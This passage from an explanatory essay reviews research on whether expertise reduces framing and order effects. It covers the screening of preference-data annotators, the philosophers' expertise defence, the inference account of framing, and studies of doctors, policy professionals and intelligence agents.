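| Ignores tone and picks at random in a close pair | 60 | 20 | 80% |
| Always picks the hedged answer in a close pair | 60 | 10 | 70% |

All three are equally good at recognising a better answer. A cut-off of 75%, the soft threshold OpenAI used, would normally exclude only the person who likes hedged answers. If the company hired the highest-scoring candidates, it would choose those who follow tone even more consistently than the researchers do. The new annotators would also agree with one another, so the screening would look successful.

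The same process would help if the researchers were less swayed by tone than most people, but no laboratory seems to have published a test of whether its reference labels change when someone rewords the answers.

Discussion can also spread a bias. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time overall, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that increase probably came from researchers pointing out mistakes that others had missed, but some may have come from one person persuading another on a close call. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

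Screening annotators by their agreement with researchers' labels makes the least sense for domain experts. Coyne argues that designers can reasonably select for agreement when they want annotators to extend the designers' judgments, but that this defeats the purpose when they want independent evidence. A cardiologist who rejects a confident answer because its dose is wrong would score lower in the screening if the researchers had missed the error.

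A better screening test would include pairs in which only the wording changes and pairs with planted errors. The company could then hire people who keep the same preference when the wording changes but switch when an error is planted in the response they preferred. It would need to test them again on new pairs, because some candidates would pass the first test by luck.

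## Are professional philosophers less affected by framing and order?

In several experiments, philosophers and a comparison group judged the same cases in different wordings or orders, a kind of test that expert annotators have rarely been given. Both changes altered the philosophers' answers. In a study of more than 1,400 academics, philosophers were about as sensitive to framing as academics in other subjects. A later experiment is consistent with philosophers being slightly less affected than lay people.

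### The expertise defence

Philosophers often test a theory by imagining a case and asking what seems true of it. For example, the theory that one should always save the greater number looks less plausible if it seems wrong to push a man in front of a train to save five others. From the early 2000s, experimental philosophers gave cases like this to ordinary people and found that the answers depended on things that should make no difference, such as which case came first. Some concluded that philosophers shouldn't trust their own reactions either.

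The expertise defence is the claim that biases found in lay people's intuitions about cases need not affect trained philosophers. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, gives the usual comparison with mathematics, where nobody distrusts mathematicians just because lay people have unreliable intuitions about infinite series.

Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2022), in *Philosophers’ linguistic expertise*, distinguish three reasons training might protect philosophers. Philosophers have had more practice with imaginary cases, may know more about the subject, and may be better at working out what a description means. Practice and subject knowledge are also the usual reasons for hiring trained annotators and domain experts.

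The two sides argued for some time over who had to prove their case. But Rini points out that they agreed the question was empirical and that answering it meant testing philosophers.

### Which dilemma comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people without an advanced degree. Some dilemmas were about killing one person to save several. Others were about whether a drunk driver is more to blame if someone happens to die, or whether harming a person is worse than failing to help. The order affected all three groups' judgments by a similar amount.

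In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 94% had doctorates, as did 87% of the others.

Each participant judged two dilemmas about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a track where it kills one person instead. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. They rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The table combines philosophers and other academics.

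| | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Gave Push and Switch the same rating | 24% | 45% |
| Gave Drop and Switch the same rating | 46% | 70% |

People judged flipping the switch more harshly when they had just judged someone for pushing or dropping a person to his death. Philosophers were not significantly less affected by this order than other academics, although they seemed slightly less affected (p = 0.08 for whether people rated both dilemmas the same).

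Specialists in ethics, by contrast, showed a larger order effect than other philosophers. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two dilemmas the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of all other philosophers. The difference between the groups wasn't quite significant either (p = 0.06), and it was one of eleven subgroup comparisons, so it is weak evidence that specialists are more sensitive to order.

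### Lives saved and lives lost

The same people then answered two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In one, a disease threatened 800 people, and in the other a nuclear meltdown threatened 600. Each person saw one problem described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. These are the shares who chose the gamble in the first problem they saw:

| | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Difference | Odds ratio |
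|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points | 7.9 |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points | 6.4 |

Philosophers were a little less willing to gamble overall, but the wording affected their choices at least as much as it affected the other participants' choices. This was true even though 62% of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects or loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

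The wording made less difference in the second problem. People who had first seen the "die" wording were more likely to gamble when the next problem used "saved", and people who had first seen "saved" were less likely to gamble when the next used "die". Schwitzgebel and Cushman think the first problem acted as an anchor for the second. A study that showed everyone both wordings and ignored the order would therefore have underestimated the framing effect. Philosophers were no less affected by the order of these problems than other academics.

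### How large an advantage could the study have missed?

The study found no significant difference in the framing effect between philosophers and others (interaction test, p = 0.41). The published interaction figure is on an unusual scale, so it takes some arithmetic to work out how large a difference the data allow.

The odds ratio in the table is the odds of choosing the gamble under the "die" wording divided by the odds under the "saved" wording. For philosophers, it is (0.79/0.21) ÷ (0.32/0.68), or about 8. Dividing the philosophers' reported odds ratio by the others' gives 7.9/6.4 ≈ 1.23. If this quotient were below 1, it would mean philosophers were less sensitive to the wording.

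Schwitzgebel and Cushman report an interaction of 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.2. That looks very precise, but they coded their variables as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0:

log odds of choosing the gamble = b₀ + b₁F + b₂P + b₃(F × P)

F is +1 for the "die" wording and −1 for "saved", and P is +1 for philosophers and −1 for others. Changing the wording therefore changes F by 2, which gives these shifts in log odds:

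philosophers' shift = 2(b₁ + b₃)

others' shift = 2(b₁ − b₃)

difference = 4b₃

The published figure is e^b₃. The ratio of the two groups' odds ratios is e^(4b₃), which is the published figure raised to the fourth power.

| | Published figure | Ratio of the groups' odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Upper end of the interval | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Reduction the study had a 95% chance of detecting | 0.81 | 0.43 |

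At the lower end, the philosophers' odds ratio would be three-quarters of the other academics', or about 4.8. If 32% of philosophers chose the gamble under the "saved" wording, about 69% would then choose it under the "die" wording, a shift of 37 points. Philosophers are therefore very unlikely to be nearly immune to this framing. Based on these data, they could be modestly less sensitive to it than other academics, or considerably more sensitive.

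The study had a 95% chance of detecting a reduction only if it was large. A ratio of 0.43 would mean that philosophers went from 32% to about 56%, roughly half the shift they showed. If the true ratio had been 0.75, the study would have had only about a one in five chance of a significant result, by a rough calculation. Without the confidence interval, the null result would provide little evidence about small advantages.

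The same conversion makes the trolley result look less certain. The published interval for the order effect on giving both dilemmas the same rating is 0.99 to 1.3, which becomes about 0.96 to 2.9. Here, a ratio above 1 means a smaller effect in philosophers. Measured as an odds ratio, the order effect could be nearly three times as large in other academics, or no different. The evidence that philosophers are no less affected is therefore stronger for framing than for order.

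The evidence is weaker still for the most relevant experts. Only 13% of the philosophers, about 65 people, claimed expertise on framing effects and loss aversion. For comparisons between subgroups of philosophers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the experts' odds ratio would have to be between a third and a fifth of the other philosophers' (converted from published figures of 0.76 at best and 0.68 at worst). The study found no sign that expertise on framing reduced its effects, but it could easily have missed a useful reduction.

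Most of the non-philosophers in the comparison group had doctorates, so the study tests whether philosophical training makes highly educated people less sensitive to framing and order. It can't show whether academics in general are less sensitive to wording than crowd raters.

### Asking people to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told a randomly chosen half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to different descriptions of the same case. These instructions nearly revealed the experiment's purpose. The same participants also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering.

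Participants who were told to reflect took longer. The median time rose from 49 to 98 seconds for the first trolley dilemma and from 45 to 77 seconds for the first disaster problem. Reflection also changed some moral judgments. Of the people told to reflect, 39% gave both trolley dilemmas the same rating, compared with 54% of the rest. But reflection did not significantly reduce the effects of framing or order among either philosophers or non-philosophers.

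That makes it less likely that telling annotators to slow down would solve the problem. Still, a minute of thought about a single description is a weak test of reflection. The instructions did not make the philosophers work through both wordings side by side, which would have shown them at once that the programmes were the same.

### Five framings and a possible small advantage

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, compared moral philosophers with lay people rather than with other academics. Everyone rated their agreement with a moral claim about each of five scenarios, always in the same order. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions expected to raise agreement or to versions expected to lower it.

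In one scenario, Focus, a man on a pier could save five swimmers by luring a shark away from them, knowing that it would then kill a fisherman. The final claim was that he should do it. One version ended by mentioning that the swimmers would be saved and the other that the fisherman would be killed, although everyone had already read about both consequences. The remaining scenarios used a version of the disease problem, a change in how people mentally account for costs, a switch between the perspectives of the person acting and an observer, and a decoy option.

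Across all five scenarios combined, framing significantly affected both philosophers and lay people. The effect was larger in lay people, but not significantly so. When each scenario was analyzed separately, philosophers showed a significant effect only for the disease-type framing, while lay people showed one for both that framing and Focus.

Horvath and Wiegmann describe Focus as a case where philosophers have a genuine advantage. This claim is too strong if it rests only on finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other. In the discussion below their article, Schwitzgebel asked how secure the philosophers' smaller effects were for Focus and for the disease-type problem. Wiegmann replied that after correcting for testing several framings, the disease-type result would still be significant but the Focus result would not. He still expected the Focus result to hold up in a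 new study.

If Wiegmann meant the difference between the groups, philosophers may be somewhat less affected by disease-type framing than lay people, even though they were no less affected than other academics in the 2015 study. The different comparison groups could explain this if a doctorate in any subject, or whatever leads people to get one, makes people less susceptible to framing and philosophy adds little. But the two experiments also used different materials and recruited different people, and Schwitzgebel wondered whether their results differed by more than chance.

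A reader also suggested that the mention of killing in Focus might act as a pragmatic cue, leading people to imagine that the man wants the fisherman dead. Horvath answered that nothing in the story suggests such a motive, so anyone who inferred it would be misreading the case. On that view, philosophers would still have an advantage, but it would come from careful reading rather than better moral judgment.

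### Which results have held up?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affected judgments about cases in both of their studies. Fischer and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which expert ethicists were no less sensitive than lay people to order or to irrelevant response options. They count eight studies that directly compared how stable philosophers' and lay people's judgments were, and irrelevant factors influenced philosophers in all eight.

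Other results have not held up as well. In the 2012 study, the order of the dilemmas also affected whether philosophers later accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than causing the same death as a side effect. With one order, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% with the other. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. The later study doesn't rule out the earlier effect, because it differed in several ways and had only 66 philosophers in the condition closest to the original.

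It is also doubtful that perspective affects moral judgments. Rini describes an experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich in which people's judgments depended on whether they imagined themselves or someone else facing a dilemma. Lay people were more likely to think that someone else was obliged to act, while philosophers were more likely to think that they themselves were. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect of perspective in either group. They think there is probably no such effect, and they cite another failed replication.

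### When better readers show a larger wording effect

Responses to moral dilemmas can depend on difficult questions of value as well as on wording. Fischer and colleagues used a simpler test, in which people judged single sentences about ordinary events. They studied linguistic salience bias, which can arise when a word has several related meanings and one is much more prominent than the others. Readers then find it hard to put aside what the prominent meaning implies. For example, "see" usually means seeing with the eyes, which implies that the object is in front of the person. Readers may still infer this when "see" means "understand".

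Participants rated how plausible sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5. In one sentence, Jack "sees the problems that lie behind him", and in a matching one, he "is aware of" them. Both are intended to mean that Jack knows what problems he had in the past. But the version with "sees" will feel odd to readers who can't put aside the idea of looking forward.

Both the 92 psychology undergraduates and the 94 philosophers found the sentences with "sees" less plausible. The average gap in plausibility, divided by how much it varied between people, was 0.40 for undergraduates, 0.78 for specialists in the philosophy of perception and 0.69 for other philosophers. The size of the gap differed significantly between the three groups (p = 0.029).

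The philosophers were therefore more sensitive to wording than the undergraduates, by the definition used for preference labels. The gap between their ratings was wider mainly because they rated the sentences with "aware of" higher. Both groups rated the sentences with "sees" similarly, close to the middle of the scale. In an earlier study, students had given plain statements of the intended meaning an average of about 4 out of 5, so the philosophers' higher ratings were also closer to correct. They seem to have understood the "aware of" sentences slightly better than the undergraduates did, but not the "sees" sentences.

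This result complicates comparisons between groups of annotators. Expertise can increase sensitivity to wording by improving judgments under only one wording, so a study also needs to measure which judgments are right. The result may not apply widely, though, because "Sees the problems that lie behind him" is clumsy English, and a low rating might fairly reflect that rather than bias.

### Immune experts and informed experts

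The expertise defence usually assumes that philosophers are immune experts, who are less affected than lay people by irrelevant factors such as wording. Schindler and Saint-Germier, whose work Fischer and colleagues discuss, offer a version that assumes philosophers are informed experts, who judge better because they know more about what matters in a case, even if irrelevant factors affect them as much as anyone.

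Here is an invented example, in which each group judges the same case in two wordings and one answer is correct.

| Invented data | Correct under wording 1 | Correct under wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 50% | 30% |
| Immune experts who know no more than lay people | 40% | 40% |
| Informed experts who are not immune | 90% | 79% |

The wording shifts the informed experts by about 0.87 in log odds, slightly more than the 0.85 for lay people. Yet the informed experts are right far more often than the immune experts under either wording. Experiments on framing and order are evidence against experts being immune, but they provide little evidence on whether experts are informed.

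In Schindler and Saint-Germier's own experiment, 484 philosophers and non-philosophers judged six cases connected with well-known thought experiments outside ethics. Such cases have no independently established correct answers, so the researchers compared the judgments with the consensus in philosophy textbooks. Philosophers' judgments were significantly closer to that consensus than non-philosophers' judgments in three of the six cases.

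That is only modest support, because philosophers may know the consensus without being better judges of cases. A study published in 2023 by Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel makes this a serious possibility. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* quotes its conclusions. The study followed undergraduates at the University of Warsaw for three and a half years, comparing philosophy students with cognitive science students to allow for the effects of age and general education.

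After the philosophy students began a course in ethics, their answers changed on the Violinist, a well-known case about whether you may disconnect yourself from a stranger who needs your body to survive. Their answers also changed on another well-known case, about whether someone can be responsible for an action when he couldn't have done otherwise. They didn't change on the Experience Machine, which is about whether a life of simulated pleasure would be a good one. The researchers found no convincing evidence that skills learned in one period affected judgments about cases the students hadn't discussed in class.

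They think that the students mostly adopted their teachers' answers to particular cases. If so, a test based on textbook cases would make philosophers look informed when they had only learned the expected answers. Critics objected that undergraduates are not professional philosophers, and the comparison students had also taken some philosophy. Maćkiewicz replied that some defenders of expertise claim it begins to develop during undergraduate study, though he accepted that this limits how far the results generalise. The study tracked how answers changed over time and didn't test whether training reduced the effects of framing.

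In an earlier experiment by Horvath and Wiegmann, which Fischer and colleagues also discuss, specialists' judgments about whether someone had knowledge agreed only partly with the textbook consensus. Measuring expertise by agreement with that consensus would count some of those specialists as mistaken about their own subject.

### Two replies on behalf of philosophers

Rini argues that the early experiments, including the 2012 study, didn't give philosophers and lay people the same task. Philosophers had taught and written about these dilemmas for years, so they would naturally report opinions they already held. Those opinions shouldn't depend on the order of the cases in a questionnaire. Rini therefore sees the order effect in philosophers as an anomaly that needs explaining. Perhaps the philosophers who were affected had no settled view and gave a fleeting reaction, which isn't the sort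 of judgment philosophers mean to build theories on.

Philosophers' familiarity with the cases is a problem for the comparison, but it should make them look less sensitive to framing and order than they are. If some of them repeated an old answer, the answers of those who judged the case afresh must have changed more than the average suggests.

Philosophers in the 2015 study also reported whether their opinions had been stable before they took part. About 40% said they had been for the trolley problem and double effect, and 26% for framing and loss aversion. Order affected these philosophers no less than the rest, although the subgroup comparisons could have missed any difference that wasn't very large.

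Rini also points out that the early effects involved only a minority of philosophers. She subtracts the percentage who approved of an action in one version from the percentage who approved in the other, and estimates that changing the perspective affected about a quarter of them. This method gives a minimum, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For the first disaster problem in the 2015 study, the same calculation shows that at least 47% of philosophers would have answered differently.

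A more promising part of her argument is that philosophers' expertise may lie in how they use their reactions. They might notice that a judgment is shaky and give it less weight, or compare it with others before accepting a theory. An experiment that records only the first answer would not measure that skill. The 2012 result on double effect seemed to show that order influenced philosophers' principles too, but the 2015 study did not replicate that result.

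Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, reject the idea that philosophers are either generally protected against bias or not protected at all. Different kinds of judgment depend on different mental processes and go wrong in different ways. For example, emotional reactions may explain why the order of trolley cases affects people's judgments, while people judging what someone else knows tend to forget that the other person lacks information they themselves have. A habit that protects against one of these errors may not protect against the other.

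Egler and Ross think the defence succeeds in at least one narrow area. Some philosophers have argued that visual illusions, such as a straight stick that looks bent in water, show that people don't directly perceive physical objects. J. L. Austin replied by examining how people ordinarily use the words in these arguments. Egler and Ross argue that his method can protect philosophers from a specific bias when they consider this problem.

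The experiment with "sees" and "aware of" doesn't contradict them, even though it tested a related bias in philosophers of perception. Those participants rated sentences one by one, and nobody asked them to analyse the verbs. Austin deliberately compared uses of a word while examining a particular argument. Any protection he gained probably came from making that comparison, and a philosopher who skips it may be as easily misled as anyone.

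## When does expertise reduce framing effects, and why?

Expertise reduces a framing effect most clearly when experts already know what other people have to guess from the wording. The best evidence comes from basketball fans. They were less affected than other people by whether a description counted the free throws a player made or the ones he missed, but just as affected by the wording of a medical question. Most studies of doctors, managers and policy professionals show framing effects too, and in one study intelligence agents showed larger effects than students.

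### What people learn from a frame

A cup that is half full is also half empty, but people don't choose between the two phrases at random. In a 2003 experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started full. Other people, who got only the description, were more likely to infer from the wording that a "half empty" cup had started full.

Sher and McKenzie developed the inference account of framing in 2006, and *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with minced beef. Speakers tend to mention whichever quality is higher than usual, so listeners can infer from "75% lean" that typical beef is less lean, and from "25% fat" that typical beef is less fatty. Shoppers who don't know how lean beef usually is can reasonably use that hint, and may do so without noticing.

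A speaker's choice of frame can also imply a recommendation. Sher and McKenzie found that people were more likely to describe a research team by its failure rate when the team was obviously inept. Listeners respond accordingly. In a 1989 experiment, people gave less money to teams when told how many projects had failed rather than how many had succeeded.

Two rival explanations treat framing simply as a bias. One is that "lean" has pleasant associations, which make the beef seem better. The other, query theory, is that the wording affects which kind of evidence people look for first, and they find more of that kind. Neither obviously explains why knowing how lean beef usually is would make someone less sensitive to the label.

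The psychologist David Mandel made a related argument about the disease problem in 2014. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If they also take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the certain option saves 200 or more people in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second. The gamble saves 200 on average in both, so switching to it in the second version makes sense.

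This probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, cite a 1993 study by Frisch in which the effect appeared even among people who agreed, on reflection, that the two versions should be treated the same. People who thought the versions involved different numbers of deaths would presumably not have agreed. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, also point out that whether two frames convey different information has to be settled case by case.

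### Can inference produce a framing effect without the frame?

Leong and colleagues tested this with 414 undergraduates, who imagined recruiting for a college basketball team. One group read that a high-school player had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and rated his value to the team from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.93 with "made" and 3.42 with "missed".

A second group read the same descriptions but estimated a typical player's shooting success rate. The estimates averaged 42% among those who read "made" and 49% among those who read "missed". The researchers then gave each estimate to someone in a third group as background information. Everyone in this group read that the player had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, so nobody saw a one-sided description. They still rated him higher when the estimate came from someone who had read "made" (5.50 on average) than when it came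 from someone who had read "missed" (4.46).

Inference can therefore produce a framing effect by itself, but it's less clear how much of the ordinary effect it produces. The gap was 1.04 points in the third group and 1.51 in the first, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.40). But the estimates are so imprecise that inference could account for all of the ordinary effect or only a small part of it. People in the first group may also never have thought about a typical player, because nobody asked them to.

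The evidence linking the frame to the estimates was not very strong either. The difference between 42% and 49% was only just significant (p = 0.046) after the researchers excluded eight people who had repeated the player's own figure. With them included, the p-value was 0.065.

### Basketball fans and free throws

If people use the frame to guess what is typical, it should affect those who already know what is typical less. The first experiment showed no sign of this, but it relied on students' ratings of their own knowledge, and only 9% called themselves very knowledgeable. The researchers also described the player as "quite unusual", which may have discouraged fans from applying what they knew.

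The second experiment was a better test. Leong and colleagues recruited 364 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, just over half of them through an advertisement for fans of the NBA, the main North American professional basketball league. Participants rated a potential recruit who had "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws. Only 6 of the 122 players in the league's statistics that season were below 60%, so a fan who knows this can tell that the record is very poor by NBA standards without relying on the wording.

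The same people rated a new treatment for a rare disease after reading either that 85% of patients survive at least five years or that 15% die within five years. At the end, they took a six-question quiz about the NBA, with ten seconds per question so they couldn't easily look up the answers. The table shows the difference in average ratings between the positive and negative wordings, as predicted by the researchers' regression.

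| Gap between the two wordings (0–10 scale) | No quiz answers correct | All six correct |
|---|---|---|
| Free throws | 2.27 | 0.56 |
| Medical treatment | 2.46 | 2.38 |

Knowledge of basketball significantly reduced the framing effect for free throws (p = 0.036) but not for the treatment (p = 0.91). If the fans had simply been more careful readers, framing should have affected them less in both cases.

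A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose people judge a player against a typical figure, which they put together from their own knowledge and the hint in the frame:

typical figure = w × (what the person knows) + (1 − w) × (what the frame suggests)

Here w is the weight, from 0 to 1, that people give to their own knowledge. That knowledge is the same under either wording, so the gap between wordings is proportional to 1 − w. The gap fell from 2.27 for people who got every quiz question wrong to 0.56 for those who got every question right. If the first group relied entirely on the frame, the second would have given their own knowledge about three-quarters of the weight.

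The result needs replicating. Leong and colleagues tested the effect of knowledge separately in each scenario, but didn't test whether it was larger for basketball than for medicine. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent puts the difference between them at about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

At a reviewer's suggestion, Leong and colleagues analyzed men and women separately and found the predicted pattern only in women. Men showed no framing effect for free throws, however badly they did on the quiz. Leong and colleagues reply that knowledge can't reduce a framing effect that isn't there. That's true, but men who know little about basketball should need the hint as much as women do. This was an unplanned analysis of smaller groups, so it isn't strong evidence against the account, but it is a reason to be cautious about the size of the reduction.

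### What the inference account predicts for professionals

On this account, expertise reduces framing effects only when experts already know the particular fact that the frame would otherwise suggest. A cardiologist may know the usual survival rate after a common operation, so she learns little from whether a colleague mentions survivors or deaths. With a new drug, she may have to rely on the wording as much as her patient does. Leong and colleagues add that a frame can still influence people who know what is typical, because it may also signal what the speaker recommends.

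Framing in disaster problems affected philosophers no less than other academics, as we would expect if this account is right. The problems give the number of people at risk and the outcome of each programme, and knowing moral philosophy doesn't help anyone judge what is typical of an imaginary epidemic.

### Doctors

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) found framing effects in all three populations they studied, including physicians. Participants found surgery more attractive relative to radiation therapy when the figures gave the probability of living rather than of dying. Leong and colleagues object that such scenarios give physicians too little context to apply what they know. This may be partly right, although surgery also became more attractive when participants were told which treatment was which, so they did use outside beliefs when they could.

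A survey in Geneva allows a direct comparison between doctors and lay people. More than 1,400 doctors and 1,100 recently discharged hospital patients read about an invented trial in which a new drug saved more lives than an old one but had more side effects. The researchers randomly varied how they presented the result. These are the shares who rated the new drug as more effective:

| Presentation of the result | Doctors | Patients |
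|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Deaths: 4% with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths reduced by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Doctors and patients answered similarly, and the presentation did not affect one group significantly more than the other (interaction test, p = 0.40). Changing from survival to deaths raised the new drug's share by 16.5 percentage points among doctors and 15.1 among patients. The 95% confidence interval, estimated from the average group size, runs from an effect about 10 points smaller among doctors than among patients to one 13 points larger. Doctors may still be modestly less affected by the wording, though there was no sign of this in the survey.

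The largest effect in the table isn't strictly a framing effect, because "reduced by a third" doesn't give the starting risk. It could describe a fall from 6% to 4% or from 0.6% to 0.4%. Only the survival and death figures contain the same information.

The gap between those two is harder to explain by inference about what is typical. That account correctly predicts that doctors' training wouldn't help much, since they couldn't know the usual results of an invented drug. But everyone saw the old drug's results and could use them for comparison, and the wording still mattered. A more likely explanation is that 96% and 94% look almost the same, while 4% is visibly a third less than 6%. Kuehnhanss and colleagues describe a similar case from 1988, in which people weighed inflation against jobs. When the figures were for unemployment (5% or 10%), 64% chose the option with more jobs, compared with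 46% when the figures were for employment (95% or 90%). When Kuehnhanss and colleagues repeated the question, the difference was smaller, 53% compared with 44%, and could easily be chance.

Readers can remove this kind of framing effect by subtracting the survival figures from 100. The Geneva researchers had expected doctors to do this more often than patients, because doctors are more used to numbers and medical research. The doctors apparently didn't, perhaps because nothing prompted them to.

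Other research suggests that doctors' experience sometimes reduces framing effects. A 1999 review of 12 articles reporting randomised trials of framing in doctors found that clinical experience, existing opinions about a treatment, costs and the risk of causing harm could all weaken the effect. This fits the idea that people rely less on wording when they have something else to base a judgement on. But a fixed opinion will protect a doctor from framing whether or not it is correct. The review also found numerous methodological flaws in the trials, and no trial measured what doctors did with real patients.

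Framing can also affect decisions about familiar treatments. In another survey, physicians considered whether to recommend removing a cancer patient's healthy breast as a precaution. About 64% recommended it when the question described an increase in mortality, and 46% when it described an equal decrease in survival. The inference account could still be right if most of the physicians didn't know the relevant survival rates.

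### Policy professionals, managers and financial advisers

Kuehnhanss and colleagues wrote three economic versions of the disease problem, about bailing out an EU member state, making a trade agreement and liberalising an industry despite job losses. They compared 59 "highly qualified" people, who had at least five years of university study and some work experience, with 68 others. The table shows how many chose the certain option when the wording emphasised gains and when it emphasised losses.

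| Scenario | Highly qualified: gains, losses | Others: gains, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Bailout | 77%, 25% | 73%, 45% |
| Trade | 77%, 41% | 63%, 59% |
| Jobs | 70%, 59% | 85%, 46% |

The wording changed the highly qualified group's choices more than the others' in the first two scenarios and less in the third. That inconsistency is unsurprising, since the published test statistics imply that some of these percentages come from only about 20 people. Neither years of study nor years of work significantly changed the framing effect in the full regressions.

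The study is also weak evidence about policy experts. Only about 6% of the sample were public officials, and a master's graduate with a year in any job could count as highly qualified, so the study mostly compares more educated people with slightly less educated ones.

In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) recruited people with more relevant jobs and gave them problems that resembled their work. Financial advisers compared pension investments, and leaders in a Norwegian municipality and a hospital compared ways of handling layoffs. A fourth experiment gave a salary problem to a general sample of employees and leaders. All 1,337 participants saw their problem in both frames and rated their preference for the risky option from 1 to 9.

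| Participants | Gain frame | Loss frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 3.16 | 3.48 | 0.32 |
| Municipal leaders | 4.30 | 4.70 | 0.40 |
| Hospital leaders and staff | 4.11 | 4.44 | 0.33 |
| General sample | 3.28 | 3.61 | 0.33 |

The effect was statistically significant in every experiment, but small. Showing everyone both frames may have made it smaller, because some people will have recognised the second version. Mayiwar's study wasn't designed to compare professionals with lay people, and only the two groups of leaders saw the same kind of problem. Still, familiarity with the topic didn't eliminate the framing effect.

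The inference account gives little reason to expect expertise to reduce the framing effect in Mayiwar's problem. An adviser who knows what pension funds usually return can rely less on the wording when someone calls a fund's performance good or bad. But Mayiwar's scenario stated the outcomes and their probabilities, so it didn't test this knowledge, even though it was about the adviser's job.

### Why might experience make framing effects larger?

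Experience with risky decisions does not always reduce framing effects. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), Valerie Reyna and colleagues gave intelligence agents, college students and other adults 30 problems framed as gains or losses. The agents, who make risky decisions for a living, showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The other adults, selected to resemble the students, were about as biased as the students or sometimes more so, but less biased than the agents.

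Reyna and colleagues had predicted this from fuzzy-trace theory. According to Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, people with more experience in a domain rely more on the gist, or simple meaning, of their options and less on exact quantities. In the disease problem, the gist of the "saved" version is a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving nobody, so someone who relies on gist will prefer the certain option. That person will prefer the gamble in the "die" version, where the gist is a choice between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying. Someone who multiplies out the probabilities will see no difference between the versions.

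Reyna thinks this habit usually serves people well, and says that such violations of textbook rationality are associated with healthier outcomes. That may be true, but the violations are still a problem for someone who needs consistent judgments.

An experiment in the study supports the explanation, because a manipulation based on the theory made the students show as much bias as the agents. The experiment doesn't show that intelligence work caused the agents' bias, because the agents may have differed from the students before they began that work.

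The two theories could both be right. People who know the usual free-throw percentage don't have to guess it from the frame. Years of intelligence work may teach people to grasp the gist quickly, but without giving them any fact that would settle an abstract gamble. A good test would give experts and lay people the same two risky choices from the experts' field, one with figures the experts know well and one with unfamiliar figures. If the inference account is right, experts should show smaller framing effects than lay people only with the familiar figures. If experience mainly strengthens reliance on gist, experts should show larger framing effects than lay people, at least with the unfamiliar figures.

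### Do the meta-analyses show an advantage for experts?

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies, which should help when each study has few experts. Two of the meta-analyses on framing offer some evidence about experts, but they don't settle whether expertise reduces framing effects. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis covered 136 studies and, according to Kuehnhanss and colleagues, found that experts were susceptible to framing, but perhaps less so than the students who take part in most experiments.

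McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants. When each person saw only one version, the wording shifted judgments by an average of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). By a standard conversion, an effect of that size would raise the share choosing the certain option from 50% to about 71%. Tversky and Kahneman's original result was much larger, at roughly d = 1.2.

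The true average is probably even smaller. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and many published results fell right at the threshold for significance. When McDonald and colleagues corrected for the missing studies by estimating their results, the effect fell to d = 0.22, which would raise a 50% share to about 60%.

Students showed an average framing effect of 0.52 and non-students 0.46, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). But non-students are a poor stand-in for experts, because the category covers anyone who isn't at university, including ordinary people recruited online. McDonald and colleagues didn't analyse experts separately, although some participants may have been doctors, since the data included medical decisions made on behalf of other people.

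Selective publication could also distort the evidence on experts. A finding that doctors are susceptible to framing is more striking than a null result from 60 doctors, and more likely to be published. This is less of a concern for the Geneva survey because it was large and compared both groups directly. The published effects from smaller studies of a single profession may well be too large.

### Practice helps if people can learn from it

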